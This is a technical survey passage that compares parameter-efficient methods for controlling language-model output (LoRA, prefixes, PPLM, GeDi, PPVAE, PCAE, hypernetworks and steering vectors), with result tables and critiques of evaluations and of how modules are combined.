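| Method | Trained numbers | Database queries (%) | Sentence pairs (%) | Chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
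| Soft prompt | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Prefix | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |

The soft prompt's low score on database queries is hard to reconcile with the common rule of thumb that soft prompts match full fine-tuning once a model has about 10 billion weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, gives that figure based on the T5 experiments. GPT-3 has 17 times as many weights, but its soft prompt still scored more than 10 points below full fine-tuning on database queries, and less than 1 point below on sentence pairs. The type of task therefore seems to matter as well as the size of the model. Setting a tone may be easier than producing exact database code, but none of these three tasks tests that.

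The comparison also came from LoRA's inventors and dates from 2021, but *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) still counted LoRA among the best-performing methods of its type.

### Guide models

Guide models rely on the rule of probability that Dathathri and colleagues applied to text. For a single token, it becomes:

p(next token | text so far, condition) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(condition | text so far + next token)

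The frozen model computes the first factor for every possible next token in a single run. An ordinary classifier would need tens of thousands of runs to compute the second factor, one for each token in the vocabulary added to the end of the text. PPLM and GeDi avoid this in different ways.

PPLM uses the classifier to adjust the model's stored keys and values, which Dathathri and colleagues call H. For each new token, the software does the following:

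1. It runs the frozen model and has the classifier estimate how likely the text is to meet the condition.
2. It calculates the gradient g of the log of that estimate, which shows how to change H to make the condition more likely.
3. It takes a small step in that direction, ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where α sets the size of the step and γ limits the effect of large gradients. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
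4. It runs the model with H + ΔH and picks a token from the new probabilities.

The classifier can be a single layer with about 1,000 trained parameters per condition for GPT-2 medium, or about 4,000 for the simplified model above. It can also be a list of words, such as "research" and "laboratory" for science, which needs no training. The score is then the total probability that the model gives to the listed words. Given the opening "The potato", GPT-2 steered by a negative sentiment classifier wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea".

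Strong steering can produce text that satisfies the classifier but reads badly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalized moving the token probabilities too far from the frozen model's own. They also blended the steered probabilities p̃ with the original ones p, in proportion to p̃^w × p^(1−w), with w between 0.8 and 0.95. The user can change the steering strength for each text, and setting it to zero gives the original model.

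GeDi (Krause et al., 2020) guides the frozen model with a small language model trained on labelled text. Each training text has its label in front, so the small model learns to write under either label. During generation, the small model runs twice, once with the requested label and once with the opposite one, and each run gives a probability for every possible next token. Comparing a token's two probabilities shows how strongly it indicates the requested label, so no separate classification is necessary.

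Suppose that the text so far is "The service was", which favours neither sentiment, and the request is for a positive review. With invented numbers, the calculation for two candidate words is:

| | "friendly" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Small model, positive label | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Small model, negative label | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Probability of "positive" if this word comes next | 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 |
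| Frozen model × probability of "positive" | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The frozen model alone made "slow" twice as likely as "friendly". After guidance, "friendly" is more than eight times as likely as "slow". The small model's estimate also depends on all the earlier words in the text. GeDi usually raises the "positive" probability to a power greater than 1, which strengthens the effect.

PPLM has to read and change the frozen model's internal keys and values, whereas GeDi needs only the frozen model's next-token probabilities and a small model with the same vocabulary. That small model is still large for a plug-in module. Krause and colleagues used one with about 345 million weights to guide a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion.

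### What a single QLoRA module achieves

Lorandi and Belz recently trained QLoRA modules to control sentiment and topic in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. The modules had rank 64 and covered both the attention and feed-forward matrices. For Llama 3 8B, that is roughly 150 to 180 million trained parameters, or about 2% of the model. Each training run made up to three passes through the data on one GPU, and the results are averages of three runs.

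The sentiment data were restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDb, and sentences from film reviews in a collection called SST-2. The topic data were the AG News summaries and the DBpedia encyclopedia descriptions. In-domain tests used openings from the datasets for the same aspect. Out-of-domain tests used the 35 short PPLM prompts and a set of image captions. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

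| Aspect | Training data | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | No module | 63.7 | 57.2 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 91.4 | 79.5 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 92.1 | 73.6 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 0.71 |
| Topic | No module | 58.5 | 37.5 | 0.22 |
| Topic | AG News | 85.1 | 58.0 | 0.62 |
| Topic | DBpedia | 69.9 | 41.7 | 0.68 |

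After correction for chance, the Yelp sentiment module and the AG News topic module score nearly the same in-domain, at 0.83 and 0.80, although sentiment control looks better without the correction. Out of domain, the modules score 0.59 and 0.44, respectively.

Unfamiliar text may explain less of the drop in out-of-domain scores than it seems to. The in-domain tests requested the label that the original text already had, so the opening never conflicted with the request. The out-of-domain tests paired each opening with every label, so a caption about children on a beach might have to begin a business news story. Shortening the captions to at most five words raised the Yelp module's accuracy from 67.8% to 82.3% and the AG News module's from 42.0% to 60.9%, which suggests that the content of the opening caused much of the difficulty.

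The gains over the frozen model also need some caution, because some of the improvement may come from learning the format and writing normal reviews. The frozen model received the label inside tags it had never learned to interpret, and its low Distinct-3 score shows that it repeated itself a lot. A plain-language instruction would have been a stronger baseline.

The choice of judge affected the measured gain over the frozen model as well as the comparison between the AG News and DBpedia modules. The AG News module raised in-domain accuracy by 27 points when classifiers judged the texts, but by only 11 points, from 73.2% to 84.6%, when a general-purpose language model did. The module's own score hardly changed. More than half of the original gain disappeared because the language model accepted many more of the frozen model's texts.

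### What the training data change

The three sentiment datasets had the same number of training examples, 24,330, so the differences between those modules come from the texts themselves. The texts differ most obviously in length, with SST-2 examples averaging 18 words, Yelp reviews 136 and IMDb reviews 231. The SST-2 module produced by far the most varied text but had the weakest control. Longer reviews gave the other modules much more text to learn from for each label, though longer outputs also have more room for repetition.

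Matching the training data to the test mattered less than one might expect. On openings from SST-2, the IMDb module scored 94.4% and the module trained on SST-2 scored 91.3%. Each sentiment test had only 100 openings, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The Yelp module's lead on out-of-domain openings is more convincing, because it appeared with all three frozen models. It may have led because Yelp covers a wider range of subjects than film reviews do.

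Adding more datasets did not reliably help either. A module trained on all three sentiment collections, with 72,990 examples, scored 91.1% in-domain on Llama 3 8B, about the same as the Yelp module. On Mistral 7B it scored 86.3%, below the 90.6% for IMDb alone. Dettmers and colleagues had similarly found that chatbots trained on 9,000 well-chosen examples outperformed those trained on 450,000 from another collection.

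The labels themselves can be a problem. For example, DBpedia's categories fit the news topics poorly. A developer who wants sports articles would do better to collect sports articles than to relabel encyclopedia entries about athletes.

Freezing the model offers some protection against narrow training data. Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt and fully fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested both on other sources. On textbook passages, the soft prompt scored 66.8 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. The soft prompt was also ahead on three of the other five sources, though by much less. Li and Liang found a smaller advantage for prefixes when they trained on news articles and tested on sports articles.

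### Which module suits a single condition

LoRA is a sensible default for a developer who can modify the model and wants every text to meet the condition. It matched or came close to full fine-tuning in the GPT-3 tests, and it adds no running time once merged into the model. QLoRA is the obvious choice if the frozen model would otherwise not fit in memory during training. The developer can later merge the module into a 16-bit copy of the model, although the module was trained with the compressed one.

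Merging is less convenient if only some requests need the condition, because the merged weights affect every text the model processes. A soft prompt or prefix doesn't change the weights, so a server can handle requests with and without it in the same batch. A soft prompt may be enough for a very large model and a simple condition, and 20 vectors take up almost no space. A prefix is the safer choice for a smaller model. It may also suit a developer with only a few hundred labelled examples, though Li and Liang's evidence for this compares it with full fine-tuning, not LoRA.

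Adapters offer little advantage over LoRA for this purpose. They perform about as well, but they slow the model down because it has to run them in sequence with its own layers. Hu and colleagues measured delays of 21% to 30% for single, short inputs to GPT-2 medium. The delay was only 2% or 3% for large batches of longer texts, so an existing adapter may not be worth replacing on a busy server.

PPLM is useful when there is no labelled text, because a list of words is enough to try out a topic. It also lets the user adjust the strength of control from one text to the next. However, it needs several extra forward and backward passes through the model for every token. GeDi avoids the backward passes and suits a developer who can see the frozen model's next-token probabilities but can't change anything inside it. But it requires training and running a second language model, which is a lot of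 extra training and computation for one condition.

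## Adding labels to the list when one is used at a time

Suppose a restaurant-review system has labels for American, Mexican and Asian cuisine, and the developer wants to add Italian. Each review needs only one of these labels, so K rises from 3 to 4 while N stays at 1. The developer can train a new module for Italian and leave the others alone, or keep a single module that takes the label as input and retrain it on all four cuisines.

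A separate Italian module leaves the Mexican reviews exactly as they were. Retraining a shared module may make them better or worse.

With either design, measured accuracy can fall even if the texts stay the same, because the classifier that judges them has more labels to choose from. For the label "business", for example, Duan and colleagues' system wrote the headline "Michael Jackson's New Album 'Xscape'", which they count as a failure because it looks like entertainment news. If the only other label had been "health", a classifier might well have accepted it as business.

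### A separate mapping network for each label

PPVAE, a system by Duan and colleagues, has one module per label and uses an auto-encoder as its frozen model. An auto-encoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a text into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which is trained with the encoder to rebuild the text from that code. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. In PPVAE's type of auto-encoder, training also pushes the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution should decode into a plausible sentence.

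The codes in PPVAE have 128 numbers. Duan and colleagues trained one auto-encoder on about 444,000 short Yelp reviews and another on about 249,000 news headlines, without using any labels, and then froze them. Positive reviews have codes somewhere in the latent space, but not necessarily close together. A small mapping network for "positive" learns to compress those codes from 128 numbers to 20 and expand them again. To write a positive review, the software then does the following:

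1. It draws 20 random numbers.
2. The second half of the mapping network expands them into a 128-number code of the kind that positive reviews have.
3. The frozen decoder turns this code into a sentence.

Each mapping network has about 22,000 weights, or 0.34% as many as the auto-encoder, and Duan and colleagues trained it on 200 labelled texts. They also tried using texts with the other labels as negative examples. The error to reduce was then

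L = L(own label) − γ × L(other labels)

where γ is a small number that sets how much the negative examples count. Reducing L makes the network better at rebuilding codes for its own label and worse at rebuilding the rest.

| Aspect | Labels | Accuracy without negative examples | Accuracy with negative examples | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Length | 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
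| Topic | 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The last column applies the correction for chance to the results with negative examples. After the correction, sentiment and topic control are equal, although their raw scores differ by almost 5 points. Length is a much easier target, since "short" means at most three words and "long" at least 12, and a word count can measure it without error. The sentiment classifier labeled only 90% of real texts correctly, and the topic classifier 97%. PPVAE's sentiment score is therefore closer to what real reviews would get from the same classifier.

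On sentiment, PPVAE scored 15 points higher with the classifier than CTRL-GEN, an older system that learns all its labels together, but human raters found little difference. Eight judges rated how well the texts matched their labels on a scale from 1 to 5, and PPVAE scored 3.29 to CTRL-GEN's 3.23. They found CTRL-GEN's sentiment texts more fluent. On topics, they rated PPVAE clearly higher for both label match and fluency.

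A module can also be highly accurate but produce little variety. A setting called β controls how much information the 20-number code carries. With β at 0, the module for long texts reached 100% accuracy, but only 0.01% of its two-word sequences were distinct, so it wrote practically the same text every time. Raising β to 5 lowered accuracy to 99.1% and increased the share of distinct sequences to 21%.

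Negative examples make the modules slightly less independent. If a developer adds "health" after training "business", the business module was trained without health headlines as negative examples. It still works as before, but it may be worse at avoiding health news than a module trained with the full list. The developer can retrain it or accept the lower accuracy. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the loss would be at most 7 points, which is the gap between training with all the negative examples and training with none.

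### One module for the whole list

Tu and colleagues objected that PPVAE needs another training run for every new label. Their alternative, PCAE, also starts from an auto-encoder, but one module learns the whole list. It stores each label as a vector of eight numbers, e, and combines it with a random latent code z:

z₁ = F₀([z; e]), z₂ = F₁([z₁; e]), z₃ = F₂([z₂; e]), …

Each F is a trained layer that takes the current code and the label as input. The decoder then generates a sentence from the last code. Tu and colleagues call this a broadcasting network because it injects the label again at every layer, and they generally got the best control with 10 or 12 layers.

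The repetition adds less than it seems to. Tu and colleagues used only linear layers, with no nonlinear function in between, and a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. Whatever the number of layers, the result has the form

final code = M z + c(label)

where M is the same matrix for every label and c(label) is a fixed vector for each one. Choosing "positive" therefore just shifts the code by a certain amount. More layers may make the module easier to train, but they don't let it represent anything new.

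A shift can only control the text if the decoder responds to it, and PCAE trains the decoder as well. Tu and colleagues describe the trained part as less than half of the pretrained model. That is far more than PPVAE's 0.34%, so PCAE is parameter-efficient only in a loose sense. Because the base model isn't frozen, a user who wants the original decoder back needs a separate copy. Retraining for a new label changes the decoder that all the old labels use.

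Tu and colleagues argue that the latent codes provide most of the control and that training the decoder only helps fluency. They cite plots where the codes for different labels form separate clusters. However, giving each label its own shift produces separate clusters if the shifts are large enough, whether or not the decoder uses them well. A test with the decoder frozen would be more informative.

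### Whether more labels lower accuracy

Tu and colleagues tested PCAE on lists of 2 to 10 labels. They built one version on BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, and another on a recurrent network trained from scratch. They also ran PPVAE on the recurrent network. The table gives accuracy in percent with 500 training examples per label, followed by the score corrected for chance.

| Labels | Text | PCAE with BART | PCAE, recurrent | PPVAE, re-run |
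|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentiments | Yelp reviews | 95.3 (0.91) | 90.4 (0.81) | 75.1 (0.50) |
| 2 tenses | Yelp reviews | 93.7 (0.87) | 89.1 (0.78) | 81.5 (0.63) |
| 4 topics | News headlines | 89.2 (0.86) | 77.9 (0.71) | 49.8 (0.33) |
| 6 topics | Yahoo questions | 38.4 (0.26) | 52.4 (0.43) | 18.5 (0.02) |
| 10 topics | Yahoo questions | 27.5 (0.19) | 22.3 (0.14) | 11.0 (0.01) |

The scores for single tasks are safer to use than the printed averages, some of which are wrong. For example, OPTIMUS, another system built on BART, has a printed average of 66.4% with 500 examples per label, the same as the recurrent PCAE. The five scores for OPTIMUS actually average 64.6%.

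Control scores fall as the list grows, even after correction for chance, but the longer list may not be the cause. Almost all of the drop for the BART version comes between 4 and 6 labels, where the corrected score falls from 0.86 to 0.26 and the text changes from news headlines to Yahoo questions. Between 2 and 4 labels, the corrected score hardly changes.

The Yahoo topics are harder to tell apart. The list of six includes both "society and culture" and "education and reference", and the list of ten adds "family and relationships" and "politics and government". The questions average about 10 words, and one about raising children could fit several of these labels. Tu and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 examples per label but don't report how accurate it is on real text, so it isn't clear how high even a perfect system could score.

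No system in the comparison scored above 33% on the ten Yahoo topics with any amount of training data. That includes SVAE, which trains the whole model for the task, so the low scores point to a problem with the data or the judge at least as much as to a limit on how many labels a plug-in module can hold.

The BART version also seems to have gone wrong on the six topics. Only 1.9% of the two-word sequences in its text were distinct, compared with 7.7% on the ten topics and 41% on sentiment. It scored 14 points below the recurrent version, although BART is the stronger base model and was ahead on the other four tasks. Such repetitive text suggests that training failed, which could have happened with a list of any length.

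A comparison between the two Yahoo tasks avoids the change of text, because the list of ten contains all of the original six. The corrected scores for PCAE at different amounts of training data were:

| Examples per label | BART, 6 topics | BART, 10 topics | Recurrent, 6 topics | Recurrent, 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

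With 100 examples per label, adding four topics barely changed the BART version's score. With 1,000 examples per label, adding them cut the score by more than half. The recurrent version lost accuracy at every amount of data, which is the best evidence in the study that a longer list makes control harder. But the ten-topic score is an average over all ten labels, so it doesn't show whether the original six got worse or the four new ones were difficult. The classifier also changed, since it had to choose among ten labels instead of six.

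PPVAE scored 11.0% on ten topics, about what random guessing would give, but this is weak evidence against separate modules. In Duan and colleagues' design, the mapping networks share only frozen weights, so adding more can't degrade the existing ones. Tu and colleagues changed this design to match PCAE by also training the decoder. Their version did much worse even on short lists, scoring 68.6% on Yelp sentiment with 300 examples per label, whereas Duan and colleagues reported 84.8% with 200. Something other than the number of labels was already lowering its scores.

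A clean test would start with two labels and add others from the same collection, without changing the base model, the number of examples per label or the training settings. One classifier would judge all the generated texts, always choosing from the full list, and the researchers would report its accuracy on real text. They would track how often the generated texts match their labels, separately for the original two labels and the new ones. Repeating the test with the labels added in different orders would show whether the length of the list matters or only which labels are on it.

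Such a test should also use a fixed rule for when to stop training. Tu and colleagues trained the BART version on each task until it reached its highest accuracy and used different learning rates for different tasks. These choices probably inflate the scores somewhat, perhaps more on some tasks than on others.

### Shared prefixes with a small addition for each label

A developer can also divide the module into a shared part and a small part for each label. Clive, Cao and Rei (2022), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, did this with prefixes on a frozen T5 model. Every attention layer reads a prefix for the label, C, a general prefix for the task, P, and then the text:

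keys = [C(label); P; K], values = [C(label); P; V]

The general prefix has between 400,000 and 8 million numbers, depending on the setup, and each label's prefix has 70,000 to 400,000. Changing the label changes only C. Clive and colleagues trained all the prefixes together, using the same helper networks to expand both the general and the label-specific ones. They found that sharing these networks made training more stable and improved the results.

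One task was to turn facts from a database into sentences, with labels for 10 categories such as "sports team". Adding a prefix for each category raised the number of trained parameters from 1.0% to 1.4% of the frozen model's size. The BLEU score, which measures word overlap, rose only from 66.95 to 67.32 on these categories. On another dataset, labels for six data sources raised BLEU from 51.20 to 51.95. The label-specific prefixes also did better than trained label tokens at the input, which can't act directly on the later layers.

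These results show that an extra label can be small, but they show little about control. BLEU doesn't measure whether a text matches the requested label, and a sentence built from facts about a football club will be about a sports team with or without the label. Clive and colleagues also didn't vary the number of labels, K, so the gains don't show how accuracy changes with it.

Clive and colleagues tested what happens when a label is missing from the list, using five database categories that were absent from training. For each one, they used word vectors to find the known category with the most similar name and borrowed its prefix, so "athlete" got the prefix for "sports team". This was hardly better than using a single general-purpose prefix for all unknown categories. It scored 56.41 BLEU compared with 56.35, and 50.39 compared with 50.02 on a newer version of the data.

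### Networks that generate modules

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. A developer can train a hypernetwork to produce a module from a description such as "write in the style of a sports report", instead of training a module for each label. The stored list can then contain descriptions instead of modules, and adding a label means writing another sentence. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used this method to generate adapters because generating all the weights of a large model was infeasible.

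Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the idea to LoRA. In the notation of *PRISP* (2026), a later paper on personalisation, the hypernetwork H takes a description t and returns the two LoRA matrices for every layer l that the module changes:

{(Aₗ, Bₗ) for every layer l} = H(t)

The frozen model then uses these matrices like any other LoRA module. According to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, Charakorn and colleagues trained hypernetworks with 5 to 55 million weights on 479 tasks.

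Sakana AI, which developed the method, compared two ways of training the hypernetwork. In one, the hypernetwork learned to copy existing LoRA modules. In the other, it generated a module, the frozen model used the module to answer a question, and the error in the answer was used to adjust the hypernetwork. Copying worked well for known tasks, and the copies matched nine original modules on those modules' own tests. It also let one hypernetwork store hundreds of modules, although the company acknowledges in its summary, *Text-to-LoRA*, that some information is lost.

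Training the hypernetwork on the tasks themselves worked better for unseen tasks than training it to copy existing pairs of A and B. One possible reason is that many different pairs have the same product, and so the same effect on the model. A hypernetwork that learns to copy pairs must reproduce the arbitrary differences between them, which carry no information about a new task.

Charakorn and colleagues found that results on unseen tasks improved as the number of training tasks increased. Descriptions that didn't match the task lowered the scores, so the modules did depend on the description. But the tasks were benchmarks such as school mathematics and science questions, where the model needs to give correct answers, which is a different problem from writing in a requested tone or on a requested topic.

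### How unseen conditions fare as training conditions increase

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of text control. Its hypernetwork generates steering vectors, which are even simpler than LoRA modules. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the frozen model's hidden state at one layer. The conditions were short descriptions, such as a request to use the syntax of the programming languages C and C++. The frozen models were two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

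Sun and colleagues varied the number of training conditions from 10 to about 16,000 and tested each hypernetwork on 500 conditions not used in its training. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for following the user's request, meeting the condition and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Success on the unseen conditions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training conditions, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which requires 100 times as many new conditions.

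| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector trained for each condition | 0.509 | n/a | 0.630 | n/a |
| LoRA module trained for each condition | 0.641 | n/a | 0.602 | n/a |
| Hypernetwork, one vector per condition | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Hypernetwork, new vector for each request | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Written instruction | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

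In the third row, the hypernetwork receives only the description, so it generates one fixed vector per condition, whatever the request. Separately trained vectors are also fixed, which makes this the fairest comparison with them. The shared hypernetwork matched the separate vectors on the smaller model and beat them on the larger one. In this comparison, covering thousands of conditions with one set of weights didn't reduce control over the conditions it had learned.

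The best version also takes the frozen model's hidden states for the current request as input, so it can adjust the vector to that request. On unseen conditions, it did better than vectors trained specifically for those conditions. It was still somewhat less accurate than on the conditions it had learned, and it scored below a written instruction. The unseen conditions don't seem to have been harder, since the written instruction scored slightly higher on them than on the learned ones.

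This experiment tests the effect of list length better than the PCAE one, because the unseen test conditions and the judge stayed the same throughout. But it doesn't show why more conditions help, since each added condition also added training examples. Sun and colleagues took the conditions from automatically written descriptions of patterns inside Gemma 2, and some of the unseen ones may closely resemble conditions in the training set. Results could be much worse for an unseen condition that resembles none of them.

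The hypernetwork is also a large addition. Sun and colleagues built it from a copy of the frozen model with some later layers removed, and trained the whole copy. Making it deeper helped more on unseen conditions than on seen ones. In tests with the smaller model, going from 2 to 20 layers raised the score from 0.549 to 0.623 on unseen conditions and from 0.707 to 0.733 on seen ones.

*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from size. Enlarging the hypernetwork from about 25 million to 1 billion weights improved accuracy by 4.5 points when it generated one update for a 4-billion-weight model, but by only 0.9 points when it generated 64 different updates to choose from or combine. The advantage over other methods also grew as the tasks became more varied.

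Researchers have since extended generated LoRA modules beyond labels. *vSFT* (2026) lists versions that absorb documents, code repositories and skills for AI agents, and adds one that updates an agent in response to a supervisor's comments. The most relevant recent test for controlling style is in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which treated each scientific author as a condition and had a frozen 4-billion-weight model write abstracts in that author's style.

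Popp and colleagues' hypernetwork reads three of the author's abstracts instead of a description. It turns them into one vector, combines this with a vector for the layer and matrix to be changed, and outputs the LoRA weights. They trained it on 203 authors and tested it on 328 new ones. They used a classifier to predict the author of each generated abstract, and a language model to compare the abstract's quality with the real one's.

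| Method | Author identified, seen (%) | Author identified, unseen (%) | Preferred to the real abstract, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 31.0 | 22.9 | 97.4 |
| LoRA module from the hypernetwork | 36.5 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| One LoRA module shared by all authors | 49.8 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Real abstracts | 53.2 | 41.5 | n/a |

The classifier could often identify the author from the subject alone, so the useful range runs from the first row to the last. The hypernetwork covered about a quarter of that range for known authors and almost half for new ones. This doesn't show that new authors are easier, because the two shares come from different authors and the range is narrow. Still, there is no sign of a collapse for authors outside the training list. The shared LoRA module, which had the three abstracts in its prompt, imitated authors more closely, but its text was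 much worse and often repetitive.

It is unclear how much of the hypernetwork's gain comes from each author's own style. Popp and colleagues point out that the generated modules might make the text more like human-written abstracts in general, which would also help the classifier. Giving each author a module generated for someone else would test this. If the classifier identified the authors just as well, the hypernetwork would have learned one useful change to the model rather than hundreds of different styles.

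## Combining separately trained modules

Suppose a developer has one module for sentiment and another for topic, and a user asks for a positive sports story. Both modules must work on the same text. The easiest solution is to combine them without more training. The developer can place prompts or prefixes side by side, add LoRA modules together, or multiply the probabilities from several guide models.

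### Concatenating prompts and prefixes

Two soft prompts, P₁ and P₂, can simply go one after the other in front of the text X:

[P₁; P₂; X]

Two prefixes work the same way inside every layer, where each supplies its own keys and values:

attention(q, [K₁; K₂; K], [V₁; V₂; V])

Attention weights still add up to 1, so adding a second prefix takes attention from the first as well as from the text. Suppose that each prefix on its own would receive 30% of the attention at some position, leaving 70% for the text. With both prefixes, the proportions become 3 : 3 : 7, so each prefix gets 23% and the text gets 54%. Each prefix and the text therefore have less influence than they had in training.

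The order of soft prompts matters too. The model processes its input from left to right, so the vectors in P₂ can attend to those in P₁, but not the reverse.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, put a trained vector for "and" between the conditions. For two conditions, the frozen model reads

[X; e₁; e_and; e₂]

where X is the user's request and e₁ and e₂ are single vectors, each trained separately to have the same effect as a written instruction. Radevski and colleagues then froze these vectors and trained only e_and, using pairs of conditions. This adds a little joint training, but the same "and" vector also serves conditions that were not part of it.

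Radevski and colleagues' system stored 15 conditions, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in lowercase. Software can check these directly, which avoids most of the problems with classifiers. They left four conditions out of the training of the "and" vector, then measured how often the model met all the active conditions when there were two or three, averaged over every possible order. They found that their vectors did better than merged LoRA modules, steering vectors or written instructions, and that vectors and instructions together did better still. The "and" vector was essential for combinations outside its training, so placing separately trained vectors side by side was not enough.

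The comparison with LoRA is weak evidence about simple addition, because the merging method first discards a random part of each module. Length and letter case are also more clear-cut than tone, but some of the requests were still hard to reconcile, such as title case in German, which capitalises all nouns anyway.

### Summing and averaging LoRA modules

For an input x, LoRA module i adds sᵢBᵢAᵢx to the output of a frozen layer, where sᵢ is the scale α/r. With N modules attached, the software can add up their outputs:

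W₀x + s₁B₁A₁x + … + s_N B_N A_N x

It can also divide the total contribution of the modules by N, which averages their outputs.

Matrix multiplication allows x to be taken outside the brackets:

W₀x + Σ sᵢBᵢAᵢx = (W₀ + Σ sᵢBᵢAᵢ)x

Summing the outputs is therefore exactly the same as summing the weight updates, which are the complete products BᵢAᵢ. The developer can add these products once, in advance, and merge the result into a 16-bit copy of the model. This method is an exception to two claims by Lorandi and Belz, who tested these rules in 2026. They argue that combining outputs preserves a structure that combining weights destroys, and that the computation needed to run the model must rise with N.

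The sum also fits into a single, larger LoRA module. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on A₂ gives two matrices whose product is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. But the rank grows, so five modules of rank 64 may need a combined rank of 320. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) averages the products from several modules, then approximates the result at the original rank by keeping only its strongest directions.

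Summing and averaging differ only in strength. Both are cases of task arithmetic, which *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) describes as multiplying the sum of the weight updates by a number λ and adding the result to the pretrained weights. Setting λ = 1 sums the updates, and setting λ = 1/N averages them, where N is the number of updates. No single value of λ is right for every pair of modules, because averaging halves the strength of each module when the two control different things, and summing roughly doubles their effect when they do nearly the same thing.

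The equation holds for each layer, but the modules' effects on the finished text aren't necessarily additive, because in later layers each module receives hidden states that the other has already changed.

### Averaging the thin matrices separately

A developer might instead average all the B matrices, average all the A matrices, and multiply the two results. This keeps the module at its original size, but it produces a different update. For two modules with the same scale, the product is

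¼ (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms multiply matrices that were never trained together. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric" because they don't correspond to anything either module learned.

An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows how badly this can go wrong:

| | B | A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
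| Module 2 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Average of the products | | | 4 |
| Averages of B and A, then multiplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two modules do exactly the same thing, yet averaging their factors cancels them out. Averaging can also make the product too large. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply to 4, but their averaged factors give 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and training settles on one more or less arbitrarily, so the result of averaging the factors separately depends on which pair each module ended up with.

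With N modules, the product has N² terms, each scaled by 1/N². If the mismatched terms canceled, five modules would each act at one twenty-fifth of their trained strength, compared with one fifth under true averaging.

Lorandi and Belz's formula for "weight averaging" is ambiguous on this point. It averages ΔWᵢ, which they describe as the weights of module i but elsewhere define as the product of its two matrices. If ΔWᵢ is the product, their weight averaging and output averaging would be identical, because all their modules had the same scale. They explain in an appendix that their software averages the two thin matrices separately. The appendix gives the same expansion, with the mismatched terms and the factor of 1/N², and the algebra is correct.

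*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) derives the same result for modules that different organisations train on private data and send to a central server. The server can multiply each pair and then average the products, as the chest X-ray system does, although the paper argues that the products can't be averaged because training adjusts only A and B.

### Multiplying the scores of guide models

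For two conditions, c₁ and c₂, the probability rule behind guide models becomes

p(next | text, c₁, c₂) ∝ p(next | text) × p(c₁ and c₂ | text + next)

Separately trained guide models don't supply the last factor. One estimates the probability of c₁ and the other that of c₂. The usual solution is to multiply them, which is correct only if the conditions are independent given the text so far:

p(c₁ and c₂ | text + next) = p(c₁ | text + next) × p(c₂ | text + next)

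For a finished text, this is often reasonable, because the words largely settle both labels. After only a few words, both labels are still open, and they may be related. Business news leans negative, for example, so an opening that could still become positive or become business news may be unlikely to become both. The following numbers are invented:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
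| Probability of "business" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| True probability of both | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The product favours word A, although word B is three times as likely to lead to a positive business story.

Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, extended GeDi in this way. They gave each condition a weight w and raised its probability to that power:

p(next | text, c₁, c₂) ∝ p(next | text) × p(c₁ | text + next)^w₁ × p(c₂ | text + next)^w₂

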